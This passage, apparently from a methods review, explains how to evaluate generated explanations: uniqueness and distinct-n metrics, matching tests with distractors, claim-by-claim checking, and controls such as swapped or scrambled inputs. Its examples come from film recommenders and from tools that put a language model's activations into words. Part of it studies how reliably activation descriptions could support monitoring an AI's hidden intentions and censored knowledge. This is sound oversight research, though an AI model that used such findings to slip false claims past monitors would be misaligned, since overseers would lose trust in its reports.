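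This is a fair defence of measuring satisfaction, but it works less well for the other goals. People who say that a text will help them choose are making a prediction, which researchers can test by comparing their expectations with their opinions after they have watched the film. Silva found that the strongest predictor of how helpful people considered an explanation was how convincing they found it, but a convincing text can also lead someone to a film she will dislike. Calling an explanation transparent is a claim about the system, so users who do so are mistaken if the explanation contains no information about how the recommender works.

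## Measuring variety and matching explanations to their cases

A researcher with the whole set of explanations can see how many viewers received the same one, which a viewer who reads only one can't. The simplest way to look for generic text is to count what the explanations have in common.

### Counting repeated sentences, features and words

Li and colleagues, who built PEPLER, used four measures of this kind. Three of them need a list of features that customers mention in their reviews, such as "bedroom" and "breakfast".

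- The *unique sentence ratio* is the number of different explanations divided by the total number, N.
- The *feature matching ratio* is the share of explanations that mention the feature in the customer's own sentence about the item.
- The *feature coverage ratio* is the number of listed features that appear in at least one explanation, divided by the length of the list.
- *Feature diversity* is the average number of features that two explanations share, or 2/(N(N − 1)) × Σ |Fₐ ∩ F_b|. The sum runs over every pair of explanations a and b, and Fₐ is the set of features in a. Despite the name, a lower number means more variety.

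Another common measure, *distinct-n*, began in research on chatbots. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) defines it as the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of words.

Suppose a system writes 100 explanations, one for each of 100 viewers, that all read "You'll enjoy [title] because it combines gripping action with deep characters". Each has a different film title, which counts as one word. The sentence mentions two of the 200 features on the list, "action" and "characters". Thirty of the viewers wrote about one of these two features in their own reviews.

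| Measure | With titles | Titles masked |
|---|---|---|
| Unique sentence ratio | 100/100 = 1 | 1/100 = 0.01 |
| Distinct-1 | 110/1,100 = 0.10 | 11/1,100 = 0.01 |
| Distinct-2 | 208/1,100 = 0.19 | 10/1,100 = 0.01 |
| Feature coverage ratio | 2/200 = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Feature diversity | 2 | 2 |
| Feature matching ratio | 30/100 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

Masking the titles drops the unique sentence ratio from a perfect score to the lowest possible value. The feature matching ratio is fairly high either way, because a fixed sentence about popular features will match many customers by chance. For example, NRT, the older system that wrote almost the same sentence for everyone, described two different hotels with "the hotel is located in a great location". This counted as a match for one of them because that customer's feature was "hotels".

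Masking doesn't help if the writing model rephrases the same generic claim each time, for example as "thrilling set pieces and complex heroes". Older systems rarely rephrased, so the unique sentence ratio caught their repetition. Sani and colleagues found ratios of 0.08 for PETER and 0.05 for ERRA on hotels. But their own system, FIRE, scored slightly above the 0.98 for customer-written sentences, even though it repeatedly mentioned the same few features.

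Random words also score well on measures of variety. Among the systems that Li and colleagues compared on hotels, one called ACMLM had the highest unique sentence ratio (0.94), the highest feature coverage (0.41) and the fewest shared features per pair (0.78). A typical output was "swimming pool swimming pools pool strip beach area". Another system, NRT, had a unique sentence ratio that rounded to zero, yet it scored four times as high as ACMLM on BLEU-1, which counts the words a text shares with a reference. *Personalized Transformer for Explainable Recommendation* (2021) adopted the unique sentence ratio because word-overlap scores like BLEU have difficulty detecting repeated sentences, but the two kinds of score are useful mainly when reported together.

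Length distorts distinct-n. As *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) points out, longer texts inevitably reuse words, even when their content is varied. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) corrects for this by dividing the number of different words by the number expected if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely. For a vocabulary of V words and a text of C words, the expected number is

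V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]

With V = 1,000, this gives about 95 different words for a 100-word text and 632 for a 1,000-word text. If the short text has 60 different words and the long one has 400, their distinct-1 scores are 0.60 and 0.40, but both corrected scores are 0.63.

Explanations can also repeat the same sentence structure. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) reports that text from GPT models used a comparatively wide range of words but still compressed more than human text. To check explanations for this kind of repetition, a researcher can compress two of them together and divide the compressed size by the original size, which is one of the measures in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025). A low ratio indicates a shared template even if the titles differ. But none of these measures takes the user or the recommender into account, so shuffling all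 the explanations among the users would change only the feature matching ratio, which depends on the customer's review.

### Comparing explanations with reviews

Most researchers in explainable recommendation also compare each explanation with something the customer wrote. BLEU and similar scores penalise paraphrase, so newer studies often use BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in the two texts. But BERTScore gives high scores even to poor matches. Sani and colleagues scrambled "I loved the spacious rooms and the beautiful city view" into "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I". The BERTScore was 0.94, although the adjectives had changed places and the sentence no longer made sense.

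A stricter method is to check the claims one at a time, which is what Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, did for six systems. A language model split Amazon reviews into single statements, about five per review, and dropped anything that explained nothing. From a review of a sweater, for example, it kept the cheap material, the cute design and the accurate sizing, but not the fact that the sweater was a gift for a sister. A second language model then scored the explanations on two measures:

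- *Precision* is the share of the explanation's statements that the review supports.
- *Recall* is the share of the review's statements that the explanation covers.

An explanation that mentioned a cute design and soft material would have a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across five product categories: toys, clothes, beauty, sports and mobile phones.

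| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| NRT | 4.4–21.0% | 0.3–10.4% |
| Att2Seq | 23.3–28.2% | 18.9–23.9% |
| CER | 19.1–26.0% | 11.8–16.8% |
| PETER | 18.5–24.4% | 12.0–15.0% |
| PEPLER | 15.7–25.6% | 12.5–20.8% |
| XRec | 23.0–32.9% | 19.1–29.9% |

The same systems had BERTScores between 0.81 and 0.90. Evidently, text can sound much like a review while agreeing with little of what the customer wrote.

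When precision is 33 percent, some of the other 67 percent of statements may still be true, because the reference is a single review. A true statement about a phone case counts against the system if that customer didn't mention it. Kabongo and Guigue call the unsupported content hallucinated, which is too strong for such cases. The scores also depend on the checker. XRec had the highest precision in four of the five categories when the language model was the checker, but it ranked last for clothes and beauty when the checker was a separate model trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another.

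Precision doesn't penalise vagueness either. The explanation "The user would appreciate the quality" is right for nearly every satisfied customer. To find out whether an explanation fits one case better than others, a researcher has to test it against those other cases too.

### How a matching test works

In a *matching test*, a judge reads an explanation without the label that connects it to its case, then tries to pick that case from several candidate users, items or activations. The judge may be a person or a language model. The wrong candidates are called *distractors*, and the score is the share of explanations that the judge matches correctly.

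If an explanation fits m of the candidates equally well, including the right one, the judge has a 1/m chance of choosing correctly. With ten candidates, an explanation that fits all of them scores 10 percent, one that fits the right candidate and one other scores 50 percent, and one that fits only the right candidate scores 100 percent. Rephrasing a generic sentence a hundred ways gives a perfect unique sentence ratio, but the matching score is still 10 percent.

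An average score doesn't show whether a system's explanations are all about equally specific or a mixture of specific and generic ones. If 40 of 100 explanations fit only their own case and 60 fit all ten candidates, the expected score is 40 + 60/10 = 46 percent. A system whose explanations each fit about two candidates would score nearly the same. Researchers can distinguish these systems by having the judge mark every candidate that fits.

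Psychologists used this approach on personality sketches long before anyone applied it to language models. In *Science versus the stars* (2008), 52 students tried to pick their own profile from a pair, one real and one bogus. They did better than chance when the profiles came from an established personality questionnaire, but not when they came from astrological charts. The students' accuracy ratings showed a Barnum effect for both kinds of profile, so the ratings, unlike the matching test, couldn't separate the informative profiles from the uninformative ones.

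### Choosing candidates and masking names

Testing a recommendation's explanation by varying both the user and the item at once can be misleading. If every candidate pairs a different viewer with a different film, an accurate plot summary will identify the right pair even if it doesn't mention the viewer. Researchers should therefore run a user test, which keeps the film fixed and varies the viewer, and an item test, which keeps the viewer fixed and varies the film. The table shows ideal scores with ten candidates, assuming that all ten films offer action and strong characters and that only one of the viewers leans towards war epics.

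| Explanation | User test | Item test |
|---|---|---|
| "You'll enjoy its mix of gripping action and deep characters" | 10% | 10% |
| A plot summary | 10% | 100% |
| "Your ratings mostly resemble those of viewers who love war epics" | 100% | 10% |
| The plot summary plus the sentence about war epics | 100% | 100% |

The last explanation passes both tests although it doesn't connect the viewer to the film. Matching measures how specific a text is to its case, and a text can be specific without giving the recommender's reason.

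The choice of distractors largely determines how hard the test is. Viewers drawn at random are easy to rule out, since even "you like action" eliminates fans of romantic comedies. For the user test, better distractors are viewers who got the same film recommendation with a similar predicted rating, but for different reasons. The two viewers in the film example, one mostly Epic Enthusiast and the other mostly Thrill Seeker, would make a good pair. However, if two viewers have the same weights for every user type, an accurate explanation will fit both, and it would be unfair to penalise the writing model for this. Results for both random and similar distractors are worth reporting, because a single score is hard to interpret unless readers know how alike the candidates were.

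The test also depends on what the judge is shown about each candidate. If the judge sees viewing histories, it can match an explanation to the right viewer just because the explanation repeats two titles from that viewer's history. The history-based explanations in the film study would do well on such a test, even though the recommender had not compared the new film with those titles. Showing the judge each viewer's weights and the descriptions of the user types would test whether the explanations reflect the recommender's own numbers.

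In the item test, the researcher should replace titles, the names of actors and characters, and other revealing names with neutral placeholders such as "[film]" or "[actor]". Otherwise, the judge can identify the film from a name and ignore the rest of the explanation. But sometimes a name is the reason, for instance when a viewer follows a particular director, so the researcher should score the explanations both with and without the placeholders.

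Masking is not enough when the explanations describe activations, because an explanation produced by text inversion, as described in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, can paraphrase the nearby text instead of quoting it. A stronger test uses distractors that share the nearby words but come from different contexts, such as the neutral phrases that occurred in responses to both solvable and unsolvable problems.

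Differences in style can also reveal which case an explanation belongs to. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) had language models explain work plans to technical experts, administrators and non-experts, and deliberately varied the tone, level of detail and format. A judge could match these explanations to their intended readers from the style alone.

Two further precautions take little effort. Shuffling the candidates prevents a judge that favours the first position from gaining an advantage. Running the test with a blank or generic text in place of the explanation should give a score near chance, and if it doesn't, something other than the explanation is revealing the answer. Small tests can also produce high scores by chance. With 50 explanations and ten candidates each, a judge that guesses would get five right on average, but would get ten or more right about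 one time in 40.

### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

The natural language autoencoders described earlier do extremely well on matching tests. Chalnev's descriptions nearly always identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates, but Chalnev warned in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* that this mostly confirms that the reconstruction works, "not that the descriptions are good".

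Further tests supported the warning. A language model used Chalnev's descriptions to answer simple questions about the original text. It identified the text's language 50.7 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, while a linear classifier on the same activations was right 99.5 percent of the time. The training text had been only in English, and adding other languages raised the language model's accuracy to 78.5 percent. On sentiment, accuracy was 72.5 percent with the descriptions and 88.5 percent with the classifier.

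In October 2026, Denamganaï separated the two abilities in one experiment. The study used a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and activations from 40 real conversations with chatbots. For each conversation, it treated the autoencoder's own text as the true account of the activation and used eight other texts as distractors.

The judge was the reconstructor, the half of the autoencoder that learned to turn text back into an activation. It converted each candidate text c into a vector AR(c), and the text's score was the cosine similarity between this vector and the real activation h:

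s(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

The result for one conversation is the share of distractors that score lower than the true account c₀:

(1/K) Σ 1[s(c₀) > s(cₖ)]

K is the number of distractors, and the bracket equals 1 when the true account wins and 0 otherwise. Denamganaï averaged this share over the conversations. Each comparison involves only two texts, so random guessing would score 50 percent on average, however many distractors there are. If the judge instead had to pick one text out of nine, guessing would be right 11 percent of the time.

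Some distractors were the autoencoder's texts for other conversations. Others were *rivals*, copies of the true account in which a language model had changed one claim and almost nothing else. For example, one account made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and its rival replaced "trademark" with "copyright". A second language model checked whether the meaning had really changed, since some edits only substituted a synonym, such as "advantages" for "benefits". It confirmed a change in 48 percent of the one-claim rivals, and the main results use only those.

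| Distractors | Comparisons that the true account won |
|---|---|
| Accounts of other activations | 100% (320 of 320) |
| The same account with one false claim | 60.2% |
| The same account with one word replaced mechanically | 48.0–50.9% |

The 60.2 percent comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The 95 percent interval, 47.1 to 72.8 percent, includes chance level. Results were similar for rivals with two or four false claims, but these rivals do not test larger errors because the rewriting model still changed only one or two words.

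The rivals, which were fluent but false, did slightly worse against the true account than the clumsy mechanical edits did. This suggests that the reconstructor is weakly sensitive to truth, though the difference is statistically fragile. Denamganaï had expected the rivals to be harder to reject than the edits.

The geometry explains why one false claim has so little effect. The reconstructor's vector normally misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves the vector by only 1.6 degrees, and almost at right angles to the existing error. If the movement were exactly at right angles, the new error would be

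arccos(cos 22° × cos 1.6°) ≈ 22.06°

Denamganaï found that making one claim in an account false increased the reconstructor's error by an average of 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for substituting another activation's account. Lightly rewording an account while keeping every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor therefore penalised rewording a true account far more than making one of its claims false.

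Denamganaï tested whether the autoencoder had developed a private way of using English, which would mean that any outside edit would confuse the reconstructor. The outside model reworded 60 accounts without changing their meaning. The median rewording moved the vector 2.1 percent of the distance that switching to another activation's account would, and shuffling the words moved it 15.2 percent of that distance. A private code is therefore unlikely to explain the result for the rivals, which kept the word order and nearly all the words.

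### Why matching can miss a false detail

Identifying an activation takes far less information than an account usually contains. Suppose that each of the eight unchanged claims in the trademark example is independently true of half of all activations. All eight would then be true of only one activation in 2⁸ = 256, which is more than enough to pick one out of 40. The ninth claim can therefore be false without affecting the match. Denamganaï's results are consistent with this. Among 40 candidates, the rivals were matched to their own activation 94.9 percent of the time and the original accounts 95.0 percent of the time.

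An explanation can also be correct but too generic to match a particular case, such as "The model is processing text." A matching test catches this kind of text but can miss a confabulation, while checking claims one at a time does the opposite. Using distractors that differ from the true account in one claim combines the two tests, because a vague explanation gives the judge no basis for choosing between the true account and the distractors.

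Denamganaï's figure of 60.2 percent assumes that a rival is false if its new content doesn't occur in the conversation, which is reasonable for claims about the conversation but not for claims about the model's plans. It also makes the much stronger assumption that the autoencoder's own text is true. Lek and colleagues found that most of the checkable claims from released autoencoders were unsupported or contradicted. If "trademark" had been wrong too, the test would have compared two false claims.

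If only half of the altered claims were originally true, and the reconstructor was at chance on the rest, an overall rate of 60.2 percent would mean that it preferred the true claim 70.4 percent of the time when there was one (0.5 × 70.4 + 0.5 × 50 = 60.2). Alternatively, the original text might have an unfair advantage because training favours wording that the reconstructor can use. This is less likely because the original text beat the mechanical edits only about half the time.

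Denamganaï treats the reconstructor as a generous judge that sets an upper limit on what a human monitor could learn, because it was trained alongside the writing model and compares the text with the real activation, which no human can read. But cosine similarity may discard useful information. A small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output distinguished original texts from reworded ones with a score of 90.3 percent, compared with 53.3 percent for cosine similarity. Nobody has tried this classifier on the rivals, so it might find a difference that the reconstructor missed.

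The study also covers only one autoencoder and one set of random choices, and 119 of the 320 places for one-claim rivals stayed empty. Anyone who read the conversation could probably tell whether it was about trademarks or copyright, although Denamganaï didn't run that comparison. The result doesn't cover claims that a reader can't settle from the conversation, such as what the model intends to do next, and a monitor would most need an autoencoder for those claims.

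### Swapping explanations between examples

Researchers can measure how useful some explanations are without a judge. People often show a language model how to do a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, sometimes with an explanation of each answer. If the explanations help because they describe their own examples, swapping them between examples should remove the benefit.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, tried this on six tasks with four language models, using six solved examples per prompt. The explanations came from people, other language models or the model doing the task. For each task, the table shows the models' average accuracy with the best-performing source of explanations. The swapped explanations came from other examples in the same dataset.

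| Task | Source of explanations | No explanations | Right explanations | Swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | People | 79.1% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | People | 72.4% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
| Spotting sarcasm | o3-mini | 58.7% | 81.6% | 75.5% |
| True-or-false logic | GPT-4o-mini | 67.1% | 92.6% | 74.5% |
| Judging causes | o3-mini | 61.9% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
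| School mathematics | The model itself | 72.4% | 76.3% | 74.1% |

On the sarcasm task, the right explanations raised accuracy by 22.9 points. Explanations swapped between examples still raised it by 16.8 points, nearly three-quarters as much. An explanation of why one sentence is sarcastic probably includes hints about sarcasm in general, and its format may also lead the model to reason before it answers.

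On the logic task, the swapped explanations gained only 7.4 points, compared with 25.5 for the right ones, perhaps because a model learns little about one expression from seeing another worked through. On two other tasks, the swapped explanations were worse than none. Swapping made almost no difference on commonsense questions, where the right explanations hadn't helped either.

These comparisons are approximate because the two prompts differed in more than their explanations. Dhaini and colleagues used a measure of faithfulness to choose the examples with the right explanations, but chose the examples without explanations at random. Even so, the sarcasm result is a reason not to treat better performance as proof that explanations are specific. Without the swapped condition, the whole 22.9-point gain would have seemed to come from explaining each example correctly.

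## Testing whether an explanation depends on the model

A matching test can show that an explanation is specific to its case, but the specific content may not come from the model being explained. In the film example, viewer A's explanation began "Your ratings mostly resemble those of viewers who love war epics". Suppose the prompt also listed the films she had rated highly, and three of them were war films. A language model could write that sentence from the titles without using the weights. The sentence would be true, specific and easy to match to her, but she could have received the same one even if a popularity list had replaced the model. An explanation of an activation can likewise come from the input text rather than the activation.

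Nobody can detect this by reading the explanation. A researcher has to change the internal quantities and see whether the text changes too.

### Five controls

Each of these controls leaves the wording of the prompt alone and changes only the quantities that the writing model receives.

| Control | If the text is just as good | If the text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the quantities | The writing model did not need them | It used them, or the gap in its input confused it |
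| Substitute another case's quantities | The specific content comes from the rest of the prompt | The quantities supplied the content, provided that the text now fits the other case |
| Shuffle the quantities among the factors | The writing model ignores which number belongs to which factor | It uses the pairing, or it reacts to an unusual combination |
| Randomize the explained model's weights | The text describes the input or the writing model's own knowledge | The text depends on what the explained model learned, or the random activations are unreadable |
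| Change one factor | The related claim does not depend on that factor | The claim depends on the factor, provided that the unrelated claims stay the same |

Withholding the quantities is the easiest control to run but one of the hardest to interpret because, as with XRec, a writing model without its usual input may do badly for unrelated reasons. Substituting another case's quantities avoids this problem because the input keeps its usual form. Another control is to change individual quantities, as in the reversed SHAP tables, where some of the writing models' claims matched expectations instead of the table.

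Similar controls are well established for other kinds of explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations, and some of the earlier reviews it lists treat randomization and robustness as standard criteria for feature attributions.

### Questions that need no activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran several of these controls on language models that explain activations. By *privileged* information they mean information that a researcher can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They tested two methods:

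- *Patchscopes* needs no training. It inserts one activation into the writing model at each of its 32 layers in turn, which gives 32 outputs, and counts the answer as correct if any of them contains it.
- *Latent Interpretation Tuning*, or LIT, trains the writing model on the LatentQA questions and gives it the activations of every token at one layer.

A common benchmark for such methods pairs short passages with questions about them. One passage is "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", with a question about the official currency. Other questions are about an athlete's sport or position, the origin of a dish, the maker of a product or the constellation of a star. As a control, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the same language model the passage and the question, but no activations. The table shows average accuracy.

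| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral-8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

A good score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a method conveys anything beyond the input. LIT never received the passage, so it must have read something from the activations, but it may have recovered only the passage itself.

To test this possibility, Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama to reconstruct the passage from the activations at layer 15. The copy reproduced it almost word for word, with a BLEU score of 95 out of 100. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed passages and averaged 64 percent, the same as LIT. Reconstructing a passage from a single activation worked much less well, but the answers still matched Patchscopes on half the tasks.

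Text inversion produces a false success here because the writing model recovers the words "New Zealand" from the activations and then supplies the currency from its own weights. The explained model had read only a phrase about a coin and may never have computed which currency the country uses, but a researcher who sees "the New Zealand dollar" may conclude that the explained model was representing the currency.

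The wording of the question can also override the activations. When Li and colleagues asked about the same coin but added that the currency must be the shekel, LIT answered, "The official currency is indeed the Shekel."

### Facts that only the explained model has learned

A better test asks for facts that are in neither the input nor the writing model's training. Li and colleagues invented 72 people and trained the explained model on 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each. They then gave it only "My name is" and a name, and asked the writing model for the person's country and favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game. There were three versions of the data:

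- **Plausible.** The facts fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- **Shuffled.** The researchers reassigned the facts at random, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- **Fantasy.** Everything is made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

The table shows how often each method named the right country for Llama.

| Data | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
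|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 36% | 72% | 17% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The shuffled data show that LIT was not reading the explained model's knowledge, even though it was right twice as often as the text-only model on the plausible data. On the shuffled data, LIT named the original, plausible country in 94 percent of cases and the country the explained model had learned in 3 percent. For example, when the explained model had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, LIT still tended to give the country his name suggests.

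A text-only baseline would not have been enough to reveal this. With Ministral, LIT named the plausible country every time, while the text-only model did so only 3 percent of the time. But the text-only model often refused to answer or rambled past the 20-token limit, so it did badly for reasons unrelated to its lack of access to the model's internals. On the shuffled data, LIT's accuracy fell to 1 percent.

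Patchscopes did better on the shuffled data for sports (24 percent) and board games (27 percent), but it had 32 attempts at each question. An ordinary Llama given 32 attempts and no activations was right 19 percent of the time in both categories.

These failures probably arose partly because the fantasy facts were only weakly present in the activations that the writing model received. The explained model had learned these facts, since it completed sentences about them with 50 to 92 percent accuracy, depending on the attribute. But it might not recall someone's favourite sport just from reading "My name is Gravos Brixuna". In a larger fantasy dataset with ten possible values per attribute, a simple classifier recovered the right value from the activations only 18 to 38 percent of the time.

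### Replacing the explained model

Randomizing the explained model's weights would remove everything it had learned, but its activations would then be unlike any the writing model had seen in training, so any garbled text the writing model produced would be hard to interpret. Li and colleagues ran a milder version of this test, using an explained model that lacked only the relevant facts.

They first trained the writing model on fantasy biographies. When the explained model had also learned the fantasy facts, LIT's accuracy averaged 24 percent over the six attributes. When they replaced the explained model with the original Llama, which had never encountered the fantasy world, the average was 27 percent. For Patchscopes, the averages were 35 and 37 percent. These scores are not impressive, since with at most ten values per attribute, guessing would already get LIT about 10 percent. But if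 the answers had come from the explained model, removing its knowledge should have lowered accuracy to the level of guessing, and accuracy did not drop at all.

### Evidence from newer methods

The methods in this study were early, and newer models that write explanations do somewhat better. For example, the activation oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained sometimes recovered facts about fictional people when those facts were not in the input.

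Natural language autoencoders can also detect changes in the explained model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on 12 models trained for the Taboo game, with "moon", "ship" or "snow" as the secret word. The writing model had trained only on the original models' activations, yet it named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. Some of these successes could be text inversion, because a writing model that recovers a hint about the moon can guess that the secret word is "moon".

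A writing model might use the word "moon" often no matter which model it describes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a control that counted how often descriptions of one model named the other models' secret words. For most models, the secret word appeared considerably more often in descriptions of that model than in descriptions of the others. This makes it unlikely that the writing model just uses certain words often, but it doesn't rule out guessing from hints.

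Other results did not depend on the activations. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether Qwen3 was hiding information about topics censored in China, such as the Tiananmen protests. The oracle seemed to do well, but it had started as a copy of Qwen3 and so had learned the same facts. It sometimes revealed more without any activations. The researchers think that training the oracle had partly undone the censorship. They recommend also running every such test without activations as a standard check.

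Text-only baselines can also show how much of a good result is achievable without the model's activations. The oracle scored 66 percent on multiple-choice questions about backtracking, while a language model that saw only the few words at that point scored 47 percent, a difference of three questions out of 15. On another backtracking task, Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle given the last 50 activations outscored a copy of the explained model that had read the full text.

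### Scrambling the labels

Some studies look for a direction in a model's activations that represents a variable, then test whether the model can report that variable or whether its explanations depend on it. The matching control repeats the whole procedure with scrambled labels.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* applies this control to an experiment in which a language model seemed to report its own activations. A classifier, trained on labels for whether each sentence described something unethical, sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced. The language model then learned from examples to predict a sentence's group. When the classifier was trained on random labels instead, its groups still depended on the activations but no longer had anything to do with ethics. The language model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group, so in the original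 experiment it had probably been judging the content of the sentences rather than reporting its activations.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used scrambled labels to study how models explain their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but at most 6.4 percent of the models' explanations mentioned the expert. An explanation might still draw on the model's internal record of the expert's choice without mentioning it. The test for this had four steps:

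1. Find a direction v in the activations that indicates which option the expert chose. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions accounted for about 95 percent of the relevant variation in new cases.
2. Erase that direction from the activation h at the point where the model gives its answer, using h′ = h − (h · v)v.
3. Measure how far the probabilities of the explanation's first word move, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the expert's choice.
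4. Repeat everything with scrambled labels, so that the fitted direction no longer indicates the expert's choice.

Erasing the real direction in Llama-3.2-3B had an effect of 0.0028, which was tiny but reliably above zero and larger than the effect of a random direction drawn to resemble the model's activations. However, the scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect with edits of about the same size. At 70 percent, only about 0.0008 would be attributable to the expert's choice. Without the scrambled direction as a control, a researcher could have reported that the explanation used the expert's choice.

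Eftekharizadeh got a similar result by copying activations from the model's answering stage into its explaining stage, which moved the explanation by 0.194. Activations from a prompt in which the expert had chosen a different option moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting outside activations of any kind.

Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the dependence is "not established", since the explanation could use the expert's choice through some other route. The control was also imperfect, because scrambling changed which pairs of options the fitting procedure compared. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure, but there the real edit was about three to twelve times as large as the control edits.

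In one experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in an autoencoder's text altered Claude's answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared that edit with a random vector, and the effect in Llama-3.2-3B passed a similar control. A stricter control would change an unrelated word in the same text and steer the model with the resulting difference.

### Stability and sensitivity

Some researchers test whether an explanation stays the same when its input changes slightly. Zhang, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *RobustExplain*, created an artificial shop with 200 products and 100 users, then had four language models explain recommendations to 20 of the users. They altered each user's history in five ways, at five levels of severity:

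- adding random items
- shuffling the order
- adding items from categories the user rarely looked at
- replacing items with ones from other categories
- deleting ratings, dates or categories

The stability score is a weighted average of how similar the original and new explanations are in overall wording, keywords, phrasing and length. Identical texts score 1. The four models' average scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.53, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as moderate robustness. The score fell only 1.7 percent, from 0.533 under the mildest changes to 0.524 under the most severe.

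These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper does not report a repeat run on the unchanged history. A language model that chooses its words with some randomness can write two different texts from the same input. If a repeat run also scored about 0.53, the changes to the history had almost no effect, whereas a score close to 1 would mean that even one random item changed the explanation a lot. The scores fell only slightly from mild to severe changes, which makes the first possibility more likely.

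High stability is not always good, either. Replacing up to half of a user's history gives the user different interests, which should often change the reason for a recommendation. But the explanations were about as stable after these replacements (0.512) as after shuffling the order of the history (0.506). In one example, the explanation for recommending a smartphone mentioned an interest in "mobile devices and electronics accessories". After the researchers added random books and household items to the history, it mentioned the more generic "electronics and various product categories".

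A writing model that gave everyone the same sentence would score a perfect 1 on all four similarities. Stability is therefore useful only alongside a test of whether the text changes when it should. The film recommender makes it easy to separate the two kinds of change. Its factorization ignores the order in which a viewer rated films, so shuffling the order should not affect the explanation, whereas moving half of the viewer's weight to another user type should. Here are some invented scores:

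| Writing model | Similarity after shuffling the order | Similarity after moving the weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one sentence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Rewords everything at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Follows the weights | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

### A test with four conditions

Manderlier and colleagues could have tested whether their film explanations depended on the factors by combining some of these controls with a matching test:

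1. Choose 200 recommendations. For each, find ten viewers who received the same film with similar predicted ratings but have different weights. One is the viewer whom the explanation addresses.
2. Write one prompt with the descriptions of the five user types, the film's rating from each type, the viewer's history and a space for the viewer's weights.
3. Generate an explanation under each of the four conditions below.
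4. Replace all titles and names in the explanations with neutral placeholders.
5. Show a judge each explanation with the ten viewers' true weights and the descriptions of the user types, and ask which viewer it is for.

For viewer A, the conditions might be:

| Condition | Epic Enthusiast | Thought Provoker | Nostalgic Visionary | Thrill Seeker | Dark Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
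| No weights | – | – | – | – | – |
| Shuffled weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Viewer B's weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The prompt should leave out the predicted rating, because the rating would contradict the shuffled weights. The system would not have recommended the film with those weights. Viewer B did receive the recommendation, so B's weights make a fairer comparison.

The result is the difference in matching accuracy between conditions. The table shows how often the judge might pick the viewer whom the explanation addresses, again with invented numbers:

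| Writing model | True | None | Shuffled | Another viewer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one sentence | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Relies on the viewing history | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Relies on the weights | 80% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Uses both | 70% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

The model that relies on the viewing history matches 60 percent of its explanations to the right viewer, whether it is given that viewer's weights or another's, so the weights contribute nothing. An ordinary matching test would miss this, and the score would look good. For the model that uses both the history and the weights, the score is 50 points higher with the true weights than with another viewer's, with a margin of error of about 8 points for 200 recommendations. It is only 30 points higher with the true weights than with none, because the model can still use the history when it has no weights, whereas another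 viewer's weights mislead it.

A writing model could still pass by always mentioning the user type with the viewer's largest weight, even when that type is not why the film scored well. Changing the film's ratings would test for this. Suppose the Epic Enthusiast's rating falls from 4.6 to 4.0 and the other four types' ratings all rise to 4.8. Viewer A's predicted rating is still 0.6 × 4.0 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 4.32, but the Epic Enthusiast is now the type that likes the film least. If the writing model still recommends the film on the grounds that fans of war epics love it, the model is not using the film's ratings.

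## Generating text that rules out other cases

Matching tests and swapped inputs reveal generic text only after a model has written it. The prompts in the film study included no other viewer or film for comparison, but researchers can supply one before or during the writing.

### Selecting facts by difference

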